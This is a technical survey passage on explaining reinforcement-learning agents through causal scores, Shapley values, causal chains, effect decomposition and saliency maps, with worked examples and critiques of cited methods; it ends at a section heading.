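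The score for distance travelled peaks at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches from accelerating to braking. The scores for the distance left and the previous step's distance travelled have the same peak. If we changed only the distance travelled as an input, its score would be zero, because the rule uses only the distance left. The causal model gives it a score because travelling further reduces the distance left.

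The previous step's speed scores zero throughout, even though speed carries the car forward and so affects when it brakes. In a single short time step, a slightly higher speed moves the car too little to reach the switching point any sooner. A feature can therefore score zero even when it has a causal path to the reward.

In blackjack, the state consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. The player can draw or stick. Wang and colleagues changed the numbers by one point and switched the ace on or off. The player's total had an action score of zero at most steps but still got a Q-value score. The ace had its highest Q-value scores at steps 2 and 5, where switching it would have changed the best move.

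They also chained copies of the model to see how earlier steps affected the fourth decision. The player's total mattered about equally at every earlier step, because a point added early stays in the total. Past actions mattered more the closer they were to the decision. Some scores duplicate each other. For example, the dealer's card does not change during play, but its current and previous values each receive the full score, so adding the scores would count the card twice.

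**Lunar Lander** is the most complex and realistic of the four problems, with eight state features and four actions. Wang and colleagues fitted linear equations to 100 landings and found three phases. The angle and sideways speed mattered most in free fall, the downward speed became more important as the craft slowed its descent, and the sideways position and speed mattered at touchdown. The causal model made little difference, since these scores were similar to those from perturbing each input alone. Only the scores for position and angle differed, because those features also affect whether the legs touch the ground.

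Wang and colleagues did not check any of these scores against interventions in the simulator, so the experiments show that the scores look plausible and differ from simpler ones in understandable ways, but do not show that their sizes are right.

### What can distort the scores

As the example of crop pests showed, the Q-value score can be large for a feature that doesn't affect the decision. One fix would be to score each feature by how it changes the gap between the Q-values of different actions. In Wang and colleagues' problem with the reward 100 × S₂ + a × S₁, the gap between choosing a = 1 and a = −1 is 2 × S₁. S₂ cancels out, as it should if the question is why the agent chose one action over the other.

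The score also depends on the size of the step, δ. In the collision problem, the car either accelerates fully or brakes fully, so any step that crosses the switching point changes the action by the same amount. Suppose the car switches when 10 metres remain. With a step of 1 metre, the score is non-zero only within 1 metre of that point. With a step of 5 metres, it is non-zero within 5 metres, but a fifth as large because the same change is divided by a larger δ. Wang and colleagues found both effects when they varied the step.

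Step size also affects the score when the policy is smooth. In another of their toy problems, the first feature raises the action directly and also drives a second feature, whose square lowers the action. With their numbers, the direct effect is +1 per unit, while the total effect of an upward step of size δ is −(5.88 + 8δ). A step of 0.1 therefore gives a score of 6.68, and a step of 0.5 gives 9.88. The total effect again has the opposite sign to the direct one, but the score doesn't show this because it is an absolute value.

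Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different step sizes and recommend the smallest practical step, but a very small step produces mostly zeros when actions are discrete. They suggest dividing all scores by the highest one, which makes the peaks comparable but does not change which moments score zero. The paper is also inconsistent about the step size it uses. One appendix gives a tenth of a feature's range for the irrigation problem, and another gives a hundredth for continuous features in general.

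### Can features of the same moment cause each other?

The total effect of speed in the braking example depends on an arrow between two features at the same time step. Researchers disagree about whether such arrows are legitimate. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) assumes that the state at one time step can affect only the reward at that step and the state at the next, which rules out such arrows. Wang and colleagues include them to keep interventions from producing impossible states.

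Causal arrows within a single time step are risky when steps are long. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) discusses a log in which a car's braking and its brake light are recorded in the same step. The recorded state then includes an effect of the action, and a program trained on the log may learn to brake in response to the light. The paper's causal model has no arrows from an action to the state of the same step, but its listed assumptions do not exclude arrows between state features.

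Shorter time steps would settle some cases. Humidity affects a crop over hours, so a model with hourly steps could draw that arrow forwards in time. Shorter steps would not help with the two distances in the collision problem, which add up to the length of the road at every instant. The arrow between them stands for a constraint, and its direction depends on which change we imagine. If the car moves, the distance travelled determines the distance left, but if the obstacle moves, only the distance left changes.

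Wang and colleagues' graph assumes that the car moves, which is why the distance travelled has a score of 0.502. If the arrow were reversed, that score would be zero. The method also doesn't entirely avoid impossible states. To score the distance left, it changes that distance but not the distance travelled, so their sum changes, which is possible only if someone has moved the obstacle. An explanation should specify which of these changes is meant.

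### Dividing the credit between features

Total effects do not add up to the change they explain, because a cause and its effect both receive credit for the same path. Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a payoff among players, avoid this. If players join a game one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average rise in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

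Shapley values can explain an agent by treating its state features as the players and, for example, its action as the payoff. The calculation then needs a rule for filling in the features that have not yet been added. Ordinary Shapley values fill them in independently of the features already added. Conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that tend to occur with those features. Causal Shapley values set the added features by intervention and let the others change in response.

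In the braking example, suppose that the average car has a speed of 10 and a stopping distance of 6, and we want to explain why the agent brakes at 2.25 instead of 2 when these are 11 and 6.5. The methods divide the extra 0.25 differently:

| Method | Speed | Stopping distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
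| Causal Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Total effect of each change | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

If speed is added first, the stopping distance changes with it and speed gets the full 0.25. If speed is added second, the stopping distance has already changed and speed adds only 0.10. Speed's causal value is the average of the two, 0.175. Conditional values split the credit equally between the two features because each gives information about the other, regardless of which one causes the other.

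The Shapley values add up to the right total, but the causal Shapley value of 0.175 is an average over two situations and does not predict the result of any single change. The total effect of 0.25 measures how much harder the agent would brake if the car went faster.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares ordinary and causal Shapley values on a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The agent receives eight numbers: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, the lever's angle and the target angle. Instead of a full causal graph, the method uses a causal order, with the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle.

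They examined three moments from runs on the real robot, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. The causal values generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and the ordinary values gave more to the distances. During the pull, the ordinary values gave the two distances over half the credit for three of the four actions. Both sets of features describe where the arm is, but the joints come earlier in the causal order, so the causal method moves credit towards them, as it does towards speed in the braking example.

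Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition, but they did not test this with people. One of their results also conflicts with that conclusion. At the moment of grasping, the lever's angle had the lowest causal score overall, although the arm needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They call this curious and suggest that some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the order.

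Because of the required format, they also had to include arrows they did not believe in. They had to place the target angle in the order even though it affects none of the other features, and the order implied that the joints affect the gripper opening. Including the target angle probably did little harm, since its score was about the same under both methods.

### Changing a fact or hiding it

Beechey and colleagues score each feature by hiding it from the agent, rather than changing it, and calculating how much return the agent would lose. The agent acts on partial information only in the state they are explaining and sees every feature in all other states. When some features are hidden, it chooses each action as often as it normally does in states where the visible features have the same values.

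In the road-sign example, each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the destination gives 10. At the second junction, a left turn leads to the destination and a right turn leads off the map. An agent that can read the sign has an expected return of 9, while one that has to guess has an expected return of 4. Reading the sign therefore raises the expected return by 5 at this junction. If the agent could work out the turn from either the direction or the distance on the sign, each of these features scores 2.5.

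Hiding a state feature and changing it can produce very different scores. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every position. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block the third square. Beechey and colleagues' method gives those two marks the highest scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. If we changed one of the marks instead, the agent would adapt and still draw, provided the new position was not already lost, so the Q-value score would be zero.

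Scores for predictions of the return are different again, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had already pointed out. In Beechey and colleagues' Mastermind example, the outcome and prediction scores for one clue have opposite signs. The agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves two possible codes. This clue gets a large positive score for the outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. It gets a large negative score for the prediction because learning that no letters were right would have been better, leaving only one possible code. Both scores are large, so they would look alike if only their absolute values were shown.

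The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly because each added feature doubles the number of combinations. A 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper has 16 features, which give 65,536 combinations. Beechey and colleagues describe this game as close to the limit of exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the values by sampling combinations instead.

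### Using interventions to find mistakes

An agent may do well in training by relying on a correlation that later breaks down, a problem called causal confusion. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a medical system that has learned to associate arm pain with heart attacks and therefore recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury. The paper's method looks for this problem before deployment.

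1. Find the critical states, which are those where the expected return is higher than in any state the agent could move to next. These are often moments when the agent is about to complete part of its task.
2. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value, and keep the altered situations that the agent has rarely or never met.
3. Let the agent continue from there for a few steps and record its return.
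4. Do the same with other policies, each of which has learned to use only some of the features.

Without the last step, an agent's failure could just mean that the altered situation is impossible to solve. If a policy that ignores some feature succeeds where the agent fails, the agent was probably relying on the wrong information.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a taxi agent that picks up passengers and takes them to one of four destinations. They added a feature describing the passenger, which usually predicted the destination, and trained the agent to use this description and ignore the destination. Their method found 16 critical states and detected causal confusion in 4 of them, one for each destination, all when the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. After they retrained the agent to use the destination once the passenger was on board, the method found no confusion. In a traffic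 problem, the method made the car in front of the agent drive through a red light, and detected that the agent was following that car and ignoring the traffic light.

Gajcin and Dusparic had planted both faults themselves. They also searched only 4 of the 32 possible feature sets for the taxi and 3 of the 64 for the traffic problem, and worked out by hand where the fault did damage in each problem. The tests show that the method can confirm a suspected fault, but not that it can find an unexpected one. The method's main strength is that it measures the actual return by running the altered situations in the simulator, so it does not depend on fitted equations.

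The same idea applies to reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite a text so that one attribute changes, such as its length, and measures the change in score. Rewriting also changes other things, such as typing errors, so *RATE* rewrites the text a second time to restore the attribute and compares the two rewrites. In a test where only reviews starting with a vowel contained typing errors, this method correctly found almost no effect of the first letter, while comparisons that used the original texts found a false one. It also found that reward models favour long answers much less than simple averages suggest. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute.

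Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, intervene on actions instead of features. They add a small random amount to every action and record the total reward of the episode. They then fit a simple model with one cause, a weighted summary of all the states and actions in the episode, and one effect, the total reward. The weights show which values of each feature, at which times, go with higher or lower reward, so this method keeps the sign. It needs no hand-drawn graph of how the features affect one another.

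The model showed that one policy for swinging a pendulum upright earned more reward when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. This finding is convincing because the starting positions are random, so the comparison between the two sides is fair. For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, the model linked low reward to swinging the arm forward too early and to balls that arrived near the outer edge of the table. The finding about the arm swing is harder to interpret. Kekić and colleagues randomised only small changes to the actions, so an early swing may partly be the agent's response to a difficult ball.

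## Tracing the path from an action to its reward

A score gives the size of an effect but not the path it takes. In the braking example, one more unit of speed changes the reward by −0.25, the sum of the effects along four paths. Someone improving the car would want to know that most of the loss comes from the longer stopping distance. Several methods therefore explain an action with a chain of variables that leads from the action to a reward.

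### Following the arrows

In the StarCraft II model of Madumal and colleagues, the agent has four actions, and each one activates some of the arrows between the nine variables:

| Action | Arrows that hold under it |
|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | workers → supply depots |
| Build a barracks | workers → barracks |
| Train soldiers | supply depots and barracks → number of soldiers |
| Attack | number, health and location of soldiers, and enemy location → enemy units destroyed and enemy buildings destroyed |

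The two reward variables are the number of enemy units destroyed and the number of enemy buildings destroyed. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, a program starts at the variable that this action changes and follows the arrows until they end. This gives the chain supply depots → soldiers → enemy units and buildings destroyed. Madumal and colleagues call this chain, together with the current value of each variable, a complete explanation.

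The arrows in the chain belong to different actions. Depots lead to soldiers only if the agent later trains some, and soldiers destroy things only if the agent later attacks. The program does not check whether the agent will do either, so the chain shows only a possible route to reward.

In a large graph, a complete chain could overwhelm the reader. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a shorter version that keeps only the variable the action changes, the reward variables, and the variables just before the rewards. They keep the end of the chain because psychologists have found that people consider the goal the most important part of an action's explanation. The full chain for the supply depot has no variables in the middle to drop, so the short version is the same.

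### Why a supply depot and not a barracks

People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. In the worked example from Madumal and colleagues, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build a barracks. The program generates its answer in four steps.

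1. Find the chain for the actual action: supply depots → soldiers → destruction.
2. Find the chain for the alternative: barracks → soldiers → destruction.
3. Work out a state in which the alternative would have been the best choice. Here it is the same state with 3 supply depots.
4. Keep only what differs, which is 1 depot against 3, and add the reward variables from the actual chain.

A template turns the result into a sentence. The user reads that it is "more desirable" to build a supply depot to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

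This sentence omits the most useful part of the calculation, which is that the agent has only one depot and would have built a barracks if it had three. It mentions neither the numbers nor barracks, so it would answer "Why build a supply depot?" equally well.

The paper also does not make clear where the 3 comes from. By its definition, variables that come before the alternative action keep their current values, and the equations simulate those that come after it. In this graph, supply depots come neither before nor after building a barracks, so they should stay at 1. Elsewhere the paper describes the 3 as the optimal number of depots at that moment, but it does not show how to calculate that number.

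The example also does not show that a depot leads to more reward than a barracks, because the counts of destruction are 10 and 7 in both states. The difference between the two actions' Q-values would show this directly.

### From a sensible action to the agent's choice

Madumal and colleagues used their equations to predict the agent's next action by picking the action with the largest predicted change. They assumed that a well-trained agent takes the action with the most impact. This method is a rough guide, partly because it compares changes in different units, such as soldiers' health and numbers of barracks.

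The rule did worst on BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot, whose agent can set each of four joint motors to any strength within a range. The model uses a separate equation for each action, so it would need infinitely many to cover every strength. The prediction rule also returns the name of an action, which cannot specify how hard to drive a motor.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, points out a more basic problem. The equations describe the environment and not the policy, so they can explain why an action is sensible but not why the agent took it. The paper's solution is to train a small decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree predicts the action through a series of tests on the state and has no more end points than there are actions, which keeps the number of tests low.

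Suppose the tree tests the number of soldiers (4) and the number of barracks (1), then predicts that the agent will build a supply depot. The program keeps only the tested variables that lie on the causal chain from supply depots to reward. Soldiers are on that chain and barracks are not, so the explanation is that the agent has 4 soldiers and aims to destroy more units and buildings.

This filter makes the explanation more sensible but can make it less faithful. The tree is the only part of the method that represents the agent's choices, and the filter removes a variable that the tree used. For example, Gajcin and Dusparic's taxi agent wrongly relied on a description of the passenger and ignored the destination. A tree that imitated this agent would test the description, but a correct causal graph would have no path from the description to the reward, so the filter would remove the evidence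 of the fault.

The tree also gives a clearer answer to "why not" questions. In one example, it predicts that the agent will build a supply depot because it has at most 5 soldiers and more than 2 barracks. To explain why the agent did not build a barracks, the program moves the number of barracks just past the threshold, from 3 to 1.99. The tree then predicts a barracks, so the agent would have built one if it had two or fewer. Unlike the 3 depots in the earlier example, this threshold comes from a model of the agent's choices.

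The paper also adds the distal action, a later action that the current one makes possible. The idea comes from psychology, where an opportunity chain has the form "A enables B, and B causes C". For example, water from a storm freezes and makes it possible for someone to slip, and the slip causes an accident. A neural network predicts the next important action from recent states and actions, and the explanation includes that action if it lies on the causal chain.

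In the paper's example, the agent trains a soldier and the user asks why it did not build a barracks. The older method's answer is that training gives the agent more soldiers, which help it to destroy things. The new method's answer adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers and that training enables an attack. It is unclear where the 18 comes from, because the paper's calculation for this example compares 10 soldiers with 5. The word "enables" is also too strong, because the network only learns which action tends to come next. If an agent always attacked after building a depot, the network would predict an attack whether or not the depot was necessary for it.

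The decision tree predicts the agent's actions better than the equations in all six environments:

| Environment | Number of actions | Equations, best of three fits | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 4, continuous | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

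The accuracy expected by chance depends on the number of actions, so random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole but only one time in six in Taxi. The tree's advantage over the equations is unsurprising, since it learns to predict actions directly and they do not. Compared with a tree of unlimited size, the small tree was at most 4 points less accurate, and in StarCraft II it was 11 points more accurate.

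### Simulating the route

Yu and colleagues use a simulated route instead of a possible one. Their learned model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so they can run it forward from any moment to build a chain. The model also handles continuous actions.

1. Start from a state and an action, which can be the agent's real action or an alternative.
2. Simulate the most likely course of the next few steps, with the agent's policy choosing the later actions. If a recording of those steps exists, use that instead.
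3. Draw a copy of every variable for each step, and connect the copies with the arrows that matter under that step's action. At the first step, leave out the arrows into any variable that the action cannot affect.
4. Let the user choose some reward components, and highlight every path that leads to them.

Yu and colleagues keep their four-step chain for Lunar Lander readable by including only two of the game's many kinds of reward, getting closer to the target and straightening up. The engines first change the craft's horizontal, vertical and rotational speeds, which then change its position and angle. Both paths are physically correct, and a score for each feature would not reveal this order of events.

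In Build-Marine, where the agent earns 1 for each new marine, they explain why the agent builds supply depots. The full explanation follows the simulated numbers:

- At once, depots rise from 7 to 11 and money falls from 505 to 330.
- After two steps, barracks rise from 1 to 3.
- After three steps, barracks rise from 3 to 6.
- After four steps, marines rise from 0 to 6, which earns a reward of 6.

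The short version of the explanation is that building depots eventually raises the number of marines from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. It leaves out the barracks, so a reader who doesn't know the game could not see how depots lead to marines.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent builds depots because barracks require them and because they supply its marines, but their numbers do not support this. A barracks requires only one depot, and the agent already had seven when it built four more. Supplies were probably not short either, since each depot in the standard game supports eight marines and the agent ended up with only six. Without the four new depots, the agent might well have produced the same six marines sooner, because it would have had more money for barracks.

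A chain can therefore be correct at every link and still credit an action with a reward that would have come anyway. It shows how the action can affect the reward, but not how much the reward depends on it. The short explanation credits all six marines to the depots, although the later decisions to build barracks and train marines also contributed.

The missing comparison is easy to make with the same model. Yu and colleagues define a contrastive explanation, which simulates an alternative action from the same state and lists the variables that turn out differently, but they do not run one for the depots. If the agent had waited and still produced six marines, the difference in reward would have been zero.

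### Chains between strategic quantities

The chains so far start from one action by one agent. In MicroRTS, a player controls many units at once, so a change in the number of enemy soldiers may result from dozens of small actions on both sides. Zhang and colleagues therefore connect strategic quantities, such as the number of barracks or long-range soldiers, and leave individual actions out of these graphs.

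They also describe a procedure for choosing these quantities. Experts on the game watch recorded play and independently propose variables. The experts then use the same clips to argue about their disagreements, and they vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. Finally, the researchers check that the program measures each variable as the experts understand it.

CausalXRL produces two kinds of graph from the same fitted decision trees. The global graph summarises the whole log and has no numbers on its arrows. A local graph describes a single moment, and each arrow has a sign and strength based on the predicted effect of raising the cause by one standard deviation.

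In the paper's example, the agent plays blue and one of its workers is building a barracks, while the red enemy is producing a heavy soldier. The local graph contains the chain blue barracks → blue ranged soldiers → red heavy soldiers. The first arrow is positive and the second is negative, so more barracks should mean more blue ranged soldiers and fewer red heavy soldiers. Blue heavy soldiers would also reduce the number of red heavy soldiers. But more of either blue type means fewer of the other, and the arrow from ranged to heavy soldiers (−0.88) is stronger than the reverse (−0.55). Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the chain through ranged soldiers a promising strategy. A few steps later, a ranged soldier from the new barracks destroyed a red heavy soldier.

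With signs and strengths, these chains give some of the information that a score does. But their last variable is the number of red heavy soldiers, not the reward, so the reader has to infer how having fewer enemy soldiers leads to winning.

The statistical threshold also affects which chains appear in an explanation, because removing an arrow removes every chain that passes through it. Zhang and colleagues compared global graphs at three levels of strictness. Raising the threshold from 90% to their standard 95% removed five arrows, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy soldiers. The rules of the game guarantee both of these influences, because only bases produce workers and only barracks produce heavy soldiers. Zhang and colleagues describe such arrows as weaker or less stable, which is true of the statistical evidence but not of the game.

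Raising the level to 99% removed the two arrows between blue heavy and blue ranged soldiers. The paper's example relies on the trade-off these arrows represent, in which building more of one type leaves fewer resources for the other.

To compare their method with an ordinary decision tree, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action to the local graphs as a variable and predicted it from its direct causes, giving more weight to causes with stronger arrows. They tested only moments for which the graph contained at least one cause of the action, so the result does not show how often the method finds no cause.

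### Dividing an effect between its paths

A complete account would include each path and its share of the effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, do this for settings where several agents act in turn. The number of paths grows exponentially with time, so they group them by whether the action affects the outcome by changing what the agents do later or by changing the environment directly.

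Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician either accepts or overrides it. In one failed case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The researchers estimate that overriding the AI and giving vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, would have had an 82% chance of success.

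They divide this 82% by comparing three versions of the case:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions by clinician and AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.820 |

Between the first and second rows, only the later decisions change, so the part of the effect that passes through the agents is 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. Between the second and third rows, only the treatment at step 10 changes, so the part that passes through the patient's body is 0.446, or 54.4%. The two parts always add up to the total effect because the second row's value cancels out.

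The division depends on the order of the changes. If we changed the treatment first, kept the recorded later decisions, and then updated those decisions, the two parts would still add up to the total but could have different sizes. This is because a method that divides the total into two parts has to assign to one part even a path like the one in the braking example, which operated only when the stopping distance and the braking could both respond.

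Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part further between the clinician and the AI. Based on the percentages they report, about 26.5% of the total effect passes through the AI's later recommendations and 19.1% through the clinician's later decisions. They suggest using these figures to assign blame. A clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond. In that case, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

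The method also divides the patient's part of the effect among time steps. Each step's share depends on how much knowing its chance events would reduce the uncertainty about this part. In the sepsis case, nearly all of it goes to step 13. The shares are useful for finding the step at which the prediction is most uncertain, but they don't measure how much of the effect passes through that step. The method could not divide this part in an environment without chance.

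A second example shows that a total reward can conceal offsetting changes. Two robots on a grid deliver objects, and a language model tells them which objects to fetch and where to take them. In the recorded run, both robots deliver pink objects and the total reward is 183.2. If the second robot picks up a green object instead, the language model sends it to a different destination by a different route, and in the printed run the total is 199.0. The green object is worth 30 less, but the penalties along the way fall from 100 to 55, and the shorter trip adds another 0.8.

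The gain of 15.8 is the net result of two much larger, opposing effects. The new route crosses green squares, where the penalty is much lower for a robot carrying a green object. With the penalties for a pink object, crossing those squares would have reduced the reward by about 160 on average. The change of route and destination alone would therefore have reduced the reward by roughly 90, while the lower penalties for the green object add roughly 105. A single score of 15.8 would make it look as if the choice of object hardly mattered.

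Triantafyllou and colleagues then make the same change, this time by having the language model tell the robot to pick up the green object. The total effect is the same, but all of it now passes through the agents, because the language model cannot change the grid directly. So two actions with the same total effect can have different explanations.

These calculations concern what would have happened in a particular case, so they need an assumption about chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and that a higher noise value never leads to an outcome lower in that order. As with the Gumbel-max model, data cannot confirm this. The researchers repeated the sepsis experiment with five other orders and reached similar conclusions about the average shares, which is reassuring, but a doctor facing blame for one decision would care about the shares in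 that case.

### When the chain is true but the agent ignores it

Suppose one StarCraft agent builds a supply depot every thirty seconds, whatever else is happening, and another builds depots only when it needs more soldiers. The method of Madumal and colleagues would explain both agents' depots with the same chain, in which depots make soldiers possible and soldiers destroy enemy buildings. The chain would be true of the game in both cases, but it would describe the reason for only the second agent's behaviour.

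Wang and colleagues' action score would distinguish the two agents. Changing the number of soldiers would never change what the first agent does, so its score for soldiers would be zero, and only the clock would matter. The decision tree in the distal method could also show that the agent relies on the clock, unless the causal filter removed it.

Yu and colleagues argue that their chains are closer to the agent's reasons when they train the agent with the same causal model they use to explain it. In Build-Marine, the model generated simulated experience for training, but a separate neural network chooses the actions without using the causal model. That network could learn to build depots at set times from simulated games just as easily as from real ones.

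Researchers could use a simulator to test directly whether the agent builds depots to support more soldiers. They could set the number of depots far above what the agent needs, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether it keeps building. If supporting soldiers is its purpose, it should stop. The Build-Marine agent might well fail this test, since it went from seven depots to eleven before it had any marines.

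## What a saliency map of an agent computes, and whether it shows causes

A causal chain comes from a model of the game, so it can be true of the game without being the agent's reason for acting. A saliency map is computed from the agent's own network, so it needs neither a causal graph nor equations for the game.

### Blurring the frame patch by patch

Greydanus and colleagues worked with agents whose network has two kinds of output. It gives one number for each action, called a logit, and a standard function called softmax turns the logits into the probabilities of choosing each action. It also gives a value estimate, V, which is a prediction of the return from the current situation. Each frame of the game reaches the network as an 80 × 80 grid of grey pixels. The procedure for one frame is:

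1. Run the network on the original frame and record the logits and V.
2. Blur the frame around one point, most strongly at the point itself and hardly at all beyond about 15 pixels. Leave the earlier frames, which also affect the network through its memory, unchanged.
3. Run the network on the blurred frame and compute two scores:
   - policy score = ½ × the sum over all actions of (logit − new logit)²
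   - value score = ½ × (V − new V)²
4. Repeat this for a point every five pixels, which takes 256 runs.
5. Enlarge the two 16 × 16 grids of scores to the size of the frame and lay them over it, with the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red.

The method blurs a patch because covering it with a grey square would add edges and colours of its own. Blurring the ball in Pong leaves it roughly where it was but makes its exact position uncertain.

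The formulas limit what a viewer can learn from the colours. Squaring removes the sign, so a blur that lowers V from 3 to 2 gets the same score, 0.5, as one that raises it from 3 to 4. The policy score can also be high when the agent's behaviour would not change. If a blur raises all of an agent's three logits by 1, the score is 1.5, but every action's probability stays the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A blur that changes the logits from 1.0, 0.9 and 0 to 0.9, 1.0 and 0 scores only 0.01, although it changes which action is most likely.

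### The value map and expected reward

Of the saliency maps, the red map comes closest to showing a causal effect on expected reward, because V is an estimate of expected return. But blurring the ball changes only the image, not the ball's position in the game, so the value score measures how much the estimate depends on that patch of the image. The method does not continue the game from the blurred frame to measure the reward the agent would receive.

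The estimate can also depend on things that do not affect the return. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five kinds of map and found that all but one regularly highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The displayed score is a good clue to how well the game is going, so a network can use it to predict the return. Hiding the digits would change the prediction, but the agent would lose points only if its choice of action depended on them. The distance on Beechey and colleagues' road signs was the same kind of clue.

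### Other maps, and one for the chosen action

Gradient maps, also called Jacobian maps, show how quickly an output would change with the brightness of each pixel. They are fast to compute, but Greydanus and colleagues object that the pixel changes they are based on often have no physical meaning. To make an object map, a program finds whole objects, such as an enemy, paints over them with the background colour and records the change in the Q-value. Attention maps show the weights that some networks give to regions of an image as part of their normal computation.

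Many saliency maps highlight anything that affects the expected return, whether or not it affects the choice of action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a chess example in which White's bishop traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it. Q-value scores had the same problem with crop pests.

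Their method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into shares with softmax. It then removes one feature, such as a piece, and calculates

saliency = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

where Δp is the fall in the chosen action's share, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the other actions' relative shares before and after the change. K is meant to reduce the score of a feature that mainly affects the other actions.

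In the following invented example, the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and its two alternatives have 1 each. The third column shows the result of applying Greydanus and colleagues' policy formula to the Q-values.

| Piece removed | New Q-values (chosen move first) | Half the sum of squared changes | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
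| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA gives the queen a score of zero because removing it lowers all three Q-values equally. Puri and colleagues want a low score for any piece whose removal only improves another move, but the pawn is such a piece and scores almost as high as the knight. Improving the alternative reduces the chosen move's share, and K can't fall below 0.59 when there are two alternatives that started equal.

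It is also debatable whether the pawn should score low. Without the pawn, the agent would have played the other move, so the pawn is a good explanation of why it didn't.

### Forty-six claims, three with further evidence

Researchers have used saliency maps to give detailed accounts of how agents behave. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall. Greydanus and colleagues saw the saliency map for the agent's value estimate light up at the far left of the wall and stay lit for about 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode".

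Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such claims. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and together they made 46 claims. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 claims had any further experimental support. None of the 21 based on gradient maps or the 9 based on attention maps did.

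The three exceptions show how simple a test can be:

- A map suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. Researchers added a pellet beside its usual route, and the agent left it there.
- A Space Invaders agent seemed to rely on shooting from the left. When researchers turned the enemy formation upside down, it kept doing so and failed to clear the ships.
- In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent seemed not to have learned to surface for oxygen. Researchers watched more games and found that it died mostly from suffocation.

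Other claims would be hard to test. One paper said that a Seaquest agent shot a diver because it "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are bright in the saliency map, what the agent is inferred to have learned from them, and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can contradict the claim.

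Eight of the 46 claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of those eight had further support. But the researchers did test the method itself. They added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert's most likely action, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. This is good evidence that a map can find an input the network uses, but it does not support claims about aiming or tunnelling, which concern what the agent does with the input.

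### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

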